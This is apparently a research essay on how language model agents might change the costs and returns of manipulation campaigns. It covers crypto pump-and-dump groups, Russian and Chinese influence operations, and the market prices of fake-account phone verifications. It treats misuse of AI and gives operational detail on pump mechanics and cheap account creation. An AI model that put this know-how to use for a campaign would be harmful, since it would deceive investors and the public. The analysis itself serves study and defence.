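# Would language model agents change the economics of coordinated manipulation campaigns?

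## What counts as a coordinated manipulation campaign, and how to count its costs and returns

A coordinated manipulation campaign is an organized effort by many accounts or people to move a price or an opinion while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Researchers have measured two kinds fairly well. In a pump-and-dump, organizers drive up the price of an asset through coordinated buying and promotion, then sell to those who bought late. The practice is as old as the stock market and is now common in cryptocurrencies. In an influence operation, a government, a party or a hired firm tries to shape public opinion or politics while concealing its source or its coordination. Both have needed people to write the messages, run the accounts and keep everyone on schedule. Language models, programs that write and converse in ordinary language, can do some of that work. How much this changes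 the economics depends on how much of the cost went to that work and on what else limited the campaigns.

### Where the boundary runs

Social media companies and securities lawyers have arrived at similar tests for manipulation, both of which depend on concealment. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) describes the company's target as groups of accounts and Pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing. *Taking a Stock to the Moon* (2021), a legal analysis of buying waves that start on internet forums, cites a court ruling that Congress meant the main US statute against manipulation to outlaw devices that persuade the public that trading reflects genuine demand "instead of a mirage". Heavy buying is lawful in itself, even when it raises the price. Under either test, a campaign can count as manipulation even if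 everything it publishes is true.

Manipulation differs from advertising, where the sponsor is visible. The *Inauthentic Behavior* rules for advertisers from Meta, which owns Facebook, let a company promote what it likes but prohibit it from using fake accounts to deceive people about its identity or about the origin, popularity or purpose of its content. A boycott or a petition drive is genuine collective action because people act together as themselves, for reasons they state. A swindler who deceives one victim from one account commits fraud without pretending to be a crowd.

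One person who runs a thousand accounts meets the definition. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for ordinary users covers networks of fake accounts controlled by "the same individual or individuals", so the number of people involved doesn't matter. This is important if software can let one person do work that used to take an office of people. An earlier version of the policy reserved its most serious category for operations that mainly sought to manipulate public debate, but the current version has dropped that condition. There is a good case for treating manipulation of prices and opinions together. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, reported that most of the fake activity they saw was spam, typically for money rather than politics.

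### Two hard cases

In January 2021, users of r/WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, bought so many shares of the video-game retailer GameStop that the price rose from $17.25 on January 4 to $347.51 on January 28. Hedge funds had bet that the price would fall. Members encouraged one another to buy, and people who bought near the top lost heavily, so the episode looks much like a pump-and-dump.

*The Doge of Wall Street* (2023), a study of market manipulation by online communities, classes GameStop and two cryptocurrency rallies that imitated it separately, as "crowd pumps". In the two cryptocurrency rallies, organizers and much of the community told people to hold the asset, whereas a pump group plans to sell it to newcomers. Attempts to get everyone to buy at the same hour failed, and the price took hours or days to peak. Staff of the SEC, the US market regulator, concluded in a report quoted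 by Fortune (2021) that positive sentiment sustained GameStop's weeks-long rise. The law professor John Coffee, in remarks reported by Law & Crime, argued that investors who express sincere views, even crazy ones, commit no fraud, and that the evidence of collusion was thin.

The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Meme War* disagrees, calling the episode coordinated market manipulation by individual investors. That label fits only if manipulation doesn't require concealment, because the forum was public and its users said what they were buying and why. Butzel's *The Law of r/WallStreetBets*, a law firm's commentary, points out that a secretly paid promoter or purchases based on false information might call for a different analysis. A covert campaign can also operate within a genuine crowd, and trading data alone may not be enough to distinguish the two. In *The Doge of Wall Street*, a detector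 trained on ordinary pump-and-dumps also flagged the Dogecoin crowd pump, using trades grouped into ten-minute blocks.

A pump group presents the opposite difficulty, because it coordinates tightly but openly, and so appears to deceive nobody. Its administrators use the messaging services Telegram or Discord to announce an exchange and a time, then name the coin to buy when that time comes. Dhawan and Putniņš (2020), in *A new wolf in town?*, read the messages around 70 randomly chosen pumps and found none that described the coin as undervalued.

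This candour does not extend to outsiders. In 27 of the 70 pumps, the administrators urged members to hold on longer so that outsiders would come in. *The Doge of Wall Street* describes how, seconds after the start, administrators give members a piece of news and ask them to spread word of the rising price on forums and Twitter. Outsiders see a rising price and excited talk, with no sign that one group arranged both. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (2018) reports that members generally know the administrators gain most, and join because they hope to sell to "greater fools". Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump*, found that prices had often begun to climb before the pump started, which suggests that insiders bought first.

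Sometimes the announcement of a pump is itself deceptive. *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,677 advertised pumps on decentralized exchanges, where programs on a blockchain carry out trades without a company in between. In 71.5% of them, the token's code let members buy but prevented them from selling. Before one such pump in October 2022, the token's creator traded it back and forth 30 times to make it look active. After the announcement, 33 buyers spent about $1,589 and received no tokens. Openly announced pump groups therefore belong in the definition, because they hide their intentions even though they don't hide their existence.

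### The parts of a campaign

A language model on its own produces text, such as a post, a translation or a reply to a skeptic. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human input. It can publish the post, read the responses and choose the next step.

Such systems could be used in different parts of a campaign. The persuasion layer is writing messages and talking to targets, which in a pump group means the success stories and the pleas to hold. The coordination layer is assigning roles, running accounts, setting timing and tracking results, as administrators do when they rank members and close the chat rooms minutes before a pump. Distribution is getting messages in front of real people through followers, ranking systems, advertisements or media outlets. A model can write a thousand posts in the time a person writes one, but they may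 reach nobody if the accounts have no followers.

### The accounting rule

For a campaign that seeks money, the sum is:

**Profit = N × a × v − C − p × L**

*N* is the number of people reached, *a* the share of them who act, and *v* the value of each act to the organizers. *C* is the total cost of content, conversation, coordination, accounts and distribution. The last term is the chance of being caught, *p*, times the loss if caught, *L*, which may range from a few banned accounts to a prison sentence. Without that term, a campaign breaks even when *a* = *C* / (*N* × *v*).

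In a sales campaign, *v* is the margin on a sale. In a pump, the organizers gain from a recruit's purchase only because it raises the price of coins they already hold. In Dhawan and Putniņš's model, the price rises by a fixed amount β for each coin bought. If the organizers hold *M* coins and each recruit buys one, each recruit adds β*M*/2 to the organizers' gross profit. In their worked example, *M* is ten coins and β is 20 cents, so a recruit is worth one dollar. Organizers can therefore raise *v* by buying more coins beforehand, without becoming more persuasive, though this also raises the price their recruits must pay.

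The terms are not independent. More messages raise *N*, and they may also raise *p* or wear out the audience so that *a* falls.

### Nearly free messages, very few buyers

Email spam shows how the rule applies when messages cost almost nothing. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured spam from inside Storm, a network of infected computers that its operators used to send it. They set up eight machines that relayed instructions between the operators' servers and the computers sending the spam. They changed the links in messages passing through these machines to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites, and counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

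Over 26 days, the senders sent 347,590,389 pharmacy emails, of which roughly 82.7 million reached a mail server. The site received 10,522 visits from real users, and 28 of them reached the purchase page, one for every 12.4 million emails sent. Sales to those 28 visitors would have brought in $2,731.88.

An affiliate seller would have kept about half the revenue, or roughly $1,370. According to anecdotal reports, spam delivery retailed for a little under $80 per million emails, so this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send. Anyone who hired a sender would have lost nearly all of that money, and hiring one would have made sense only if delivery were about 20 times cheaper. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably selling the drugs themselves, at roughly the cost of two or three good programmers. They estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the network, which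 implies revenue of about $7,000 a day for the whole pharmacy campaign.

The study cites rough figures for direct mail of at least $250 per thousand letters and a response rate of 2.15%, or about $12 per response. Spam at $80 per million messages is some 3,000 times cheaper to send, but filters and recipients' indifference offset most of this saving. At that price, each visit to the pharmacy site would have cost about $2.60, less than a fivefold improvement on direct mail, and a visit is a weaker result than a response to a letter. Each purchase would have cost close to $1,000.

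Storm also illustrates the last term of the rule. Of 40,864 sending machines, 81% were on a widely used blacklist, and for those added during the study, the median delay was 1.5 hours. So *p* was high, but *L* was tiny because the machines belonged to strangers. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their conversion rates to other settings, and a conversation with a capable language model is very different from a templated pill advertisement. But in other settings too, the cost of a message can differ greatly from the cost of a result.

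### When a state pays

An influence operation usually has no sales, so *v* drops out and the sponsor needs another measure of return. One option is to divide total cost, including *p* × *L*, by genuine engagement, meaning views, replies, shares or purchases by real people outside the campaign. A stricter measure divides the same cost by the number of people whose opinion the campaign changed.

The cost per view and the cost per changed opinion can differ widely. Suppose an operation costs $100,000, gets two million genuine views, each from a different person, and changes the mind of one viewer in a thousand. That is five cents per view and $50 per changed opinion. If most of the viewers already agreed, the cost per changed opinion rises even though the cost per view stays the same. Engagement is much easier to count than changed opinions, and a contractor who reports to a client has an obvious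 reason to prefer it. For a state, *L* consists largely of lost accounts, exposure and diplomatic trouble, and some governments may give all of these little weight.

### The limit on savings

Suppose people's labour makes up a share *s* of a campaign's cost and agents do the same work *k* times more cheaply. The labour part shrinks from *s* to *s*/*k*, and the rest, 1 − *s*, stays as it was. The new cost as a fraction of the old is

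**s/k + (1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − 1/k)**

With *s* = 0.7 and *k* = 20, this comes to 0.035 + 0.3, or 33.5% of the old cost. Making labour twenty times cheaper therefore makes the campaign only about three times cheaper. Even free labour would leave 30% of the old cost. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computing, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

| Labour share of cost | New cost if labour is 5× cheaper | 20× cheaper | Free |
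|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 71.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 44% | 33.5% | 30% |
| 90% | 28% | 14.5% | 10% |

Labour's share of a campaign's costs matters more than the exact price of the agents. If labour is 30% of the costs, raising the saving on labour from fivefold to twentyfold lowers the total only slightly.

The formula holds for a campaign that keeps the same size and methods. It does not account for a change in *a* if agents persuade better than the people they replace. It also cannot be used to estimate the cost of campaigns that nobody ran before because they would have taken too many hours, such as those that involve long private conversations with every target.

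Cutting costs to a third can also change profits by a larger factor. If a campaign spends $100 to earn $110 and its cost falls to $33.50, its profit rises from $10 to $76.50, leaving aside the risk of being caught. A campaign that earned only $40 on the same outlay would go from losing $60 to making $6.50, so the number of campaigns worth running may grow faster than the saving suggests. A spammer who rented Storm's services at retail would not have seen such gains, because almost all of the bill was for delivery.

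## Crypto pump-and-dump groups: organization, scale and profits

Pump groups spend almost nothing on sending messages, because anyone can open a Telegram channel for free and a single post goes to every subscriber. Organizers still need buyers who have already put money on the right exchange and will spend it within seconds of a signal. Much of a pump group's organization serves to find and prepare these buyers.

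### From recruitment to the sell-off

Organizers post invitation links on Reddit, Bitcointalk and similar forums. According to *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, they usually wait until a group has more than 1,000 members before running a pump. They announce the hour and the exchange a few days ahead so members have time to move funds there.

Li, Shin and Wang reconstructed a large pump from July 4, 2018. Big Pump Signal, a group with more than 70,000 Telegram followers, had scheduled it for 7 p.m. UTC on Binance, then the largest cryptocurrency exchange. An hour and a half before the start, the administrator reminded followers and urged them to bring in other investors, then sent more reminders at 34, 20, 10, 5 and 2 minutes. Three seconds early, the administrator posted the name of the coin, Nexus, and about 28,800 followers viewed the message. The price jumped 52%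 almost immediately. Ten minutes later it had fallen 24.5% from its peak, to about 15% above where it began. In that time people made 4,153 trades worth about $1.5 million, in a coin that had barely traded during the previous hour.

Administrators typically post a review within half an hour of a pump. It usually gives the starting and peak prices, and mentions the trading volume or duration only if they are impressive. A newcomer who scrolls back through the channel therefore sees large gains that hardly any member could have made.

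### What a ten-second lead is worth

Some members learn the coin's name before others. Most of the groups in *The Doge of Wall Street* ranked members by how many people they had brought in, and gave higher ranks the name earlier. At Big Pump Signal, five invitations earned a one-second lead, 40 earned four seconds, and 250 earned ten seconds. Other groups sold early access, typically for 0.01 to 0.1 bitcoin, or about $310 to $3,100 at January 2021 exchange rates.

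These leads are short, but the pumps are short too. Li and colleagues calculated average returns by time of purchase across 500 pumps on three centralized exchanges (companies that match buyers with sellers) and 1,496 on PancakeSwap, a decentralized exchange.

| Time of purchase | Centralized exchanges | PancakeSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten minutes before the announcement | 13.5% | 152% |
| 0–10 seconds after | 5.7% | 63% |
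| 10–20 seconds | 1.3% | 23% |
| 20–30 seconds | −0.1% | 10% |
| 30–40 seconds | −0.9% | −1% |
| 40–50 seconds | −1.3% | −11% |
| 50–60 seconds | −1.1% | −16% |

The figures for centralized exchanges are inferences, because those exchanges do not publish who traded. They are calculated as if a buyer starts selling as soon as the ten-second interval ends and faces no competition from other sellers. The PancakeSwap figures come from real accounts, but they may overstate early buyers' returns, because Li and colleagues assumed that people who still held tokens after ten minutes could sell them at the going price. That assumption fails for tokens whose code stops buyers from selling, as in most of the pumps that Cernera and colleagues later examined. If organizers were already using this trick in 2021, buyers could not have collected some of the returns in the right-hand column.

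Even so, the drop from one row to the next explains why members work for a higher rank and why the system suits the organizers. An early place is worth something only if other people buy later, and a member who brings in 250 people supplies some of those later buyers. The organizers reward recruiters with an earlier place, and the new recruits bear most of the cost.

The ranks also appear to be visible in trading records. *The Doge of Wall Street* describes two bursts of buying during Big Pump Signal's pump of a coin called OAX. It attributes the first, worth about 65 bitcoin, to privileged members, and the second, worth 26 bitcoin and two seconds later, to ordinary members. Almost 10 bitcoin worth of OAX was sold during the first burst. One sale of more than 4 bitcoin was made at 41% above the starting price, probably through an order that the administrators had placed in advance.

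### A small pump in numbers

*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* follows another pump trade by trade. On November 14, 2018, at least four channels, the largest with 12,333 members, pumped a dormant coin named after the football club Borussia Dortmund. The coin traded on Cryptopia, a small exchange in New Zealand. The first channel posted the name at 19:30:04, and the first purchase followed within a second. Eighteen seconds of buying took the price from 35 satoshi (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) to a peak of 115. The slowest channel posted the name at 19:30:23, when the price was already at its peak. Three and a half minutes after the start, the price was below its opening level.

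The exchange's records show whether the buyer or the seller started each trade by accepting the best price on offer. Buyers who did so paid 1.06 bitcoin for about 1.62 million coins, an average of 65 satoshi each. Sellers who did so received 0.58 bitcoin for about 1.22 million coins, an average of 47 satoshi each. The two groups were probably much the same people, since the coin had hardly traded before. If so, they lost about 28% on the coins they sold and kept almost 400,000 coins that few people wanted. In total, they spent 0.48 bitcoin more than they received, or about $2,700 at the study's average exchange rate.

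How much of this the organizers kept depends on how many coins they had bought beforehand. If they had bought all 1.62 million at the opening price of 35 satoshi, they would have spent 0.57 bitcoin and made a profit of 0.49 bitcoin, or about $2,800. Their actual profit was probably lower, because fast members and earlier holders also sold as the price rose. For 180 pumps on Cryptopia, the study's estimate of the organizers' profit averages 0.24 bitcoin, or about $1,400.

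The whole pump involved only 322 trades, although 1,376 people viewed the largest channel's announcement. Even if a different member had made each trade, only a few percent of that channel's members would have taken part.

### How many pumps there were, and what they earned

The largest count of pumps, nearly 5,000, comes from *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* (Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues, 2019). The paper's December 2018 version lists 3,767 on Telegram and 1,051 on Discord. The published version, *An examination of the cryptocurrency pump-and-dump ecosystem* (Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues, 2021), keeps 3,421 after removing duplicates and incomplete records. It classes only about a tenth of these as open pumps, which usually come with a countdown. Many of the others came from channels that avoided the word "pump" and just named a coin and a target price.

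The median price rise was 7.7% for the open pumps and 4.1% for the disguised ones, and over the six months the rise held steady for the open pumps but shrank for the disguised ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Hamrick and colleagues took the largest five-minute jump within 48 hours on either side of the signal, and a thinly traded coin will often jump at some point in four days without a pump. Li and colleagues, who used the exact time of each announcement, found average rises of more than 25% on centralized exchanges.

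| Study | Period | Pumps | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and colleagues | January–June 2018 | 3,421 | Median rise of 3.5% on Discord and 5.1% on Telegram |
| *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* | June 2018–February 2019 | 412, with profit estimates for 348 | Organizers made about 199.5 bitcoin ($1.1 million) |
| *The Doge of Wall Street* | July 2017–January 2021 | 902, by 20 groups | Big Pump Signal's 41 pumps produced $343 million of trading |
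| Li and colleagues, centralized exchanges | May 2017–August 2018 | 500 | Insiders made about $10,000 per pump |
| Li and colleagues, PancakeSwap | September 2020–December 2021 | 1,496 | Insiders made about $1,300 per pump |

Dhawan and Putniņš, whose model of a recruit's value appears in the previous section, used very similar data from centralized exchanges. According to Li and colleagues, the two researchers' results confirm the pattern of prices and trading volumes.

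At its peak in January 2018, Big Pump Signal had more than 200,000 members on Telegram and 250,000 on Discord. Its biggest pump, in May 2018, generated about $37 million of trading over more than nine hours. Most of that was people trading with one another, so the total is a poor measure of profit.

The profit estimates are much smaller. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* estimates $1.1 million in total, or about $3,300 per pump, with three quarters of it coming from 51 pumps on Binance. The calculation assumes that organizers bought just before the start and sold everything while the price was rising. Li and colleagues counted anyone who bought in the ten minutes before the announcement as an insider, which includes paying members and misses organizers who bought earlier. Cernera and colleagues estimated that organizers took over $7 million from pumps of tokens that members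 could not sell, or roughly $2,700 per pump, and made a profit in 99.3% of them. The studies differ in method and market, but all suggest that a typical pump earns its organizers between $1,000 and $10,000.

### Tracing the organizers

Administrators use aliases, so it is easier to count pumps than to find out who runs them. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEUS*, tried to identify the organizers from the order in which channels post. Their system collected 27.4 million messages from 2,103 Telegram channels, picked out those that named a coin with prices at which to buy and sell, and grouped messages about the same coin into events.

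To estimate which channels follow others, Perseus then drew a link from one channel to another if the second repeatedly posted soon after the first. The link was stronger if the two often took part in the same events. The researchers labelled some channels by hand as "masterminds", which direct a campaign, and others as "accomplices", which pass the message on. They trained a neural network to distinguish the two using each channel's position among the links, the price rises after its posts and how often its target prices were reached.

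In a test on February 2024 data, 80% of the channels Perseus flagged were ones the researchers had labelled as masterminds, and it flagged 71% of all channels with that label. Between February 16 and October 9, 2024, it flagged 438 masterminds across 322 cryptocurrencies, though the paper's introduction also gives the number as 290.

These masterminds are channels, and Perseus does not identify the people behind them. The test scores measure agreement with the researchers' own judgment, since there were no confessions or court findings to check against. The messages set buying and selling prices for up to three days, which makes them more like ordinary trading tips than countdown pumps. Fu and colleagues call these "crowd-pumps", a term that *The Doge of Wall Street* uses for rallies like GameStop's. Five of the masterminds targeted Bitcoin, but a few Telegram channels probably could not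 push the price of the largest cryptocurrency very far.

The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking number, $3.24 trillion. This is the trading volume above the usual level between each message and the next price peak, so any ordinary rally would add to it. For profits, Fu and colleagues cite an outside estimate of $241.6 million for pump-and-dumps on decentralized exchanges in 2023. That figure is rough, because anyone making such an estimate from blockchain records has to guess which price collapses were deliberate.

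### Newly issued coins

More recent studies have turned to meme coins, which anyone can create in seconds and which have no purpose beyond speculation. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) found signs of manipulation in 82.6% of the best-performing coins. The full sample was 34,988 coins on four blockchains, according to *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026). The 82.6% applies only to the best performers, and one of the signs, a few people owning most of the supply, need not involve deception.

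Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded all 200,443 launches over 88 hours in September 2026 on pump.fun, the main site for creating such coins on the Solana blockchain. A formula sets each coin's price, which rises as buyers pay in SOL, Solana's currency. Sellers receive SOL that buyers have put in, so an early buyer's profit comes directly from later buyers.

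Gafarov looked for groups of accounts that repeatedly bought the same coins together, shared funding or moved money among themselves. On coins where at least two known members of such groups were active, the members together took out an average of 0.21 SOL more than they put in, compared with 0.04 SOL for other early buyers with similar timing and spending. Those who bought after the first minute put in 2.34 SOL more than they took out. Most of that money went to other early buyers, the coins' creators and fees, and only a small part went to the groups. The later buyers did slightly better than break even on the coins they sold, so their losses came from the coins they still held. Gafarov does not call the groups manipulators, because blockchain records do not show intent.

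### Why people join

The PancakeSwap records allowed Li and colleagues to follow individual accounts from one pump to the next. They left out anyone who had bought before the announcement, which gave them 88,556 cases of an outsider taking part in a pump. In 95% of these, the person bought more than 20 seconds after the announcement, and the average loss was 41%. Even the faster outsiders lost 9.5% on average. (This calculation divides a person's profit from a whole pump by the most they had invested in it, so the results differ from those in the table of purchase times.)

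One explanation is that pumps attract gamblers. People who had previously bought very low-priced coins, which, like lottery tickets, offer a small chance of a huge gain, were more likely to join. Another explanation is overconfidence. Frequent traders, who tend to overrate their own skill according to stock market research, also joined more often. Dhawan and Putniņš favour the same two explanations, but could test them only with data on markets and pumps. The account data are better, but both measures are still indirect, because someone who constantly trades cheap new coins will come across more pump groups than other people do, whatever their temperament.

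The evidence on learning is stronger because it tracks what the same people did next. Of the late buyers who had lost money in a pump, 7.3% joined the same channel's next one, compared with 21.3% of those who had made money. Counting those who stayed away as zero, the previous winners lost an average of 4.8% in the next pump and the previous losers lost 2.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that people mistake luck for ability and come back to lose more. The previous winners' average loss was larger mainly because more of them returned. Dividing by the share who returned gives an average loss of about 23% for returning winners and 36% for returning losers, so the winners may have had a little skill, but far too little to profit.

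There is also some evidence that members hope to sell to a "greater fool". They are willing to pay for early signals. At Big Pump Signal, administrators used to set a target price for each pump, but members kept selling just below it to get out ahead of the others, so the administrators stopped. The hope of reselling at a profit had some basis for fast buyers on centralized exchanges, where purchases in the first ten seconds made money on average. It looks weaker on pump.fun, where Gafarov simulated a trader who bought at the first sign of a coordinated group. All 32 versions of the strategy lost between 4% and 11% per trade and did no better than buying coins at random.

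Organizers also encourage people to expect larger gains than pumps usually produce. Announced targets on centralized exchanges averaged a 212% gain, about eight times the average price rise, and the average target on PancakeSwap was 1,371%. Larger groups tended to set higher targets. These inflated targets make it hard to say how many members knowingly took a bad bet and how many believed the advertising.

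### Followers as revenue and as a cost

A pump creates no wealth, so the organizers' profits have to come from people who bought later. The exchange also collects fees from both the buyer and the seller. *The Doge of Wall Street* gives a typical fee of 0.1% to 0.2% for each side, which would come to between $3,000 and $6,000 on the $1.5 million of trades in the Nexus pump.

This limits what fake followers can do for a pump group. Fake accounts can make a channel look popular or spread talk of a rising price, but they bring no money. Organizers who fund the accounts' purchases are selling to themselves and paying fees on every trade. The accounts are profitable only if they draw in real people who buy late.

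Insiders profit more from groups with more real followers, but profit grows much more slowly than membership. In Li and colleagues' regression, doubling a group's membership is associated with about 0.07 bitcoin more insider profit per pump on centralized exchanges (7% of the average) and about 0.5 Binance Coin more on PancakeSwap (17%). These are correlations, and the Cryptopia pump showed that membership is a poor guide to the number of buyers.

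Organizers also give up some profit to keep followers. Each second of advance notice gives a ranked member a chance to buy cheaply at the organizers' expense. Enough members have to profit now and then to keep the rest interested, but most do not stay long. Only about 10% of the outsiders who took part in a PancakeSwap pump joined the same channel's next one. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* found that 168 of 315 surviving channels had been silent for a month. Some administrators may have deleted their messages to cover their tracks. Others had probably abandoned channels whose members had lost too much, and opened new ones to recruit people who had not yet been through a pump.

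## Influence operations: staff, fake accounts, budgets and reach

A government that pays for an influence operation needs people to notice and believe accounts that have no history and no friends, but it doesn't need them to buy anything. Until recently, this took an office full of staff. Court filings and leaks show fairly well what some of these offices spent and produced, but it is much harder to establish whether they changed anyone's mind.

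### The Internet Research Agency

The best-documented office belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online before the 2016 US presidential election. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment*, filed in February 2018, alleges that the company employed hundreds of people. Separate departments handled graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, computer systems and finance. By July 2016, more than 80 employees worked on the "translator project", which targeted the United States.

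The project's "specialists" created accounts that appeared to belong to Americans, and worked day and night shifts to match US time zones. The company gave them lists of US holidays so they could post suitable messages. Other employees tracked how often American political groups posted and how many comments they drew. Two managers toured the United States for three weeks in June 2014 to gather material. Much of the work was therefore research and scheduling rather than writing.

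Companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts, funded Project Lakhta, which targeted Russians, Ukrainians, Americans and citizens of the European Union. In September 2016 the project's monthly budget exceeded 73 million rubles, or $1.25 million. Only a portion of the project's money went to activity aimed at the United States, according to the US Department of Justice.

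Both the project's budget and its actual spending are known. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit against the project's chief accountant, puts actual expenses at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. The figures come from reports in which the accountant itemized expenses, even garbage disposal, for Prigozhin's companies. They are the operators' own figures, but she compiled them to get costs reimbursed, so they are probably more reliable than a sales pitch.

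Advertising was a small part of the total. The proposed budget for January to June 2018 was more than $10 million, including about $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram advertisements, and $18,000 for "bloggers" and "developing accounts" on Twitter. Together these items were less than 1% of that budget. Spending on distribution was higher than that, because the budgets also covered bought posts, promotion of news items and rented software.

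Holt's examples do not include the wage bill, so we cannot use them to calculate the labour share *s* from the first section. Wages were probably the largest expense, because the project employed hundreds of people. Spending in 2016, including rent, equipment and advertising, was $40,000 per person if 300 people worked on the project and about $13,000 if 900 did.

### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that specializes in election campaigns, sells its services to the Russian state. According to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of President Putin's office, directs the agency. The agency's director took notes on at least 20 meetings with that office between April 2022 and April 2023. The agency and a sister company run a campaign known as Doppelganger, which copies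 the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post*, fills the copies with articles against supporting Ukraine, and uses fake accounts and advertisements to bring in readers.

The websites cost very little. Payment records in the affidavit cover nine web addresses used for news brands the campaign invented. The operators paid $251 for all nine, or about $28 each, including the first month of website software. At that price, the 32 addresses the FBI sought to seize would have cost about $900.

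Filling the comment sections took far more work. One internal plan set a target of 1,000 comments a day in each country, or 60,000 a month for France and Germany combined. If a comment takes two minutes to write and post, 1,000 comments take 33 hours, a full day's work for about four people. The plan also warned against linking to the agency's own sites in these comments, because social networks delete large numbers of links to little-known sites as spam.

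In a proposal for Ukraine in 2024, the agency planned to spend at least four months building an audience before spreading any propaganda. It would create 60 social media communities posing as local news groups in 20 regions, publish harmless news in them, and use advertising to reach a combined 100,000 subscribers, or about 1,700 each. A later plan, translated in the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, describes four websites styled as think tanks, each with a target of 50 articles a month.

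All of these numbers are targets that a contractor set for itself, and some of its measures of success had little to do with its work. According to a newsletter by pdjukes, *'Engineering Human Souls'*, one leaked document defined success in Germany as the far-right AfD party polling at 20%, and another set the same figure for the National Rally in France. Many things affect a party's support, so the contractor could take credit for a rise it did not cause.

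FinChannel reported that the agency also says in its records that it made a meme mocking Ukraine's president, which drew 86,000 reshares after Elon Musk, the owner of X, posted it. Even if that is true, the meme spread because of Musk's audience.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the agency. They concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its position. Public alarm can turn part of the loss from being caught (*L* in the first section's accounting rule) into a gain for a contractor that has to convince its client that it matters.

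Check First's *Influence by Design* found that the campaign ran more than 8,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and continued to advertise there after governments had sanctioned the agency.

The agency also works offline. VSquare reports that files obtained by the news outlet Delfi Estonia link the agency to planning a provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men.

### China's "cyber special operations"

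OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links a ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against dissidents, critics and foreign politicians. According to the reports, 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other provinces had similar teams. The user described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams also used open-weight models, but the program still employed at least 300 people.

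These are all the user's own claims, and OpenAI could match only some of them to activity it could see. An official who reports to superiors has reason to exaggerate, so one unflattering figure is more believable than the rest. The user said the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

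Even this may overstate the genuine response, because an operation with thousands of accounts can produce 300 comments by itself. But the threshold also leaves out posts that fewer real people answered.

OpenAI checked one campaign more closely. In October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but a status report later that month indicated the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators searched for the campaign's hashtag and found memes on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, along with videos on YouTube. The videos had single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so there may have been more posts than the investigators could find. Still,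 the view counts they found are consistent with the low figures in the user's report.

Another part of the program aimed to silence particular people, so views are the wrong measure of its success. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. The operators claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan account. Such a campaign can succeed even if it reaches only its target, and a sponsor may think that worth the salaries.

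### What a fake account costs

Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text it a code. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to their numbers, so a buyer can register accounts without owning any phones. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) used this market to estimate the cost of fake accounts.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of verifications for more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers identified 17 vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of them at a time and keeps the others in reserve. It also records each vendor's stock of verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, which can be used to calculate the cost of 1,000 verifications.

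| Country or platform | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 | $100 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 | $110 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 | $890 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $1,020 |

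Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo identification. An operation that targets Japan can avoid the Japanese price on some platforms. On Facebook, an account registered in one country can comment on another country's politics without most readers noticing. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to phone numbers that other users can see, so a foreign number stands out.

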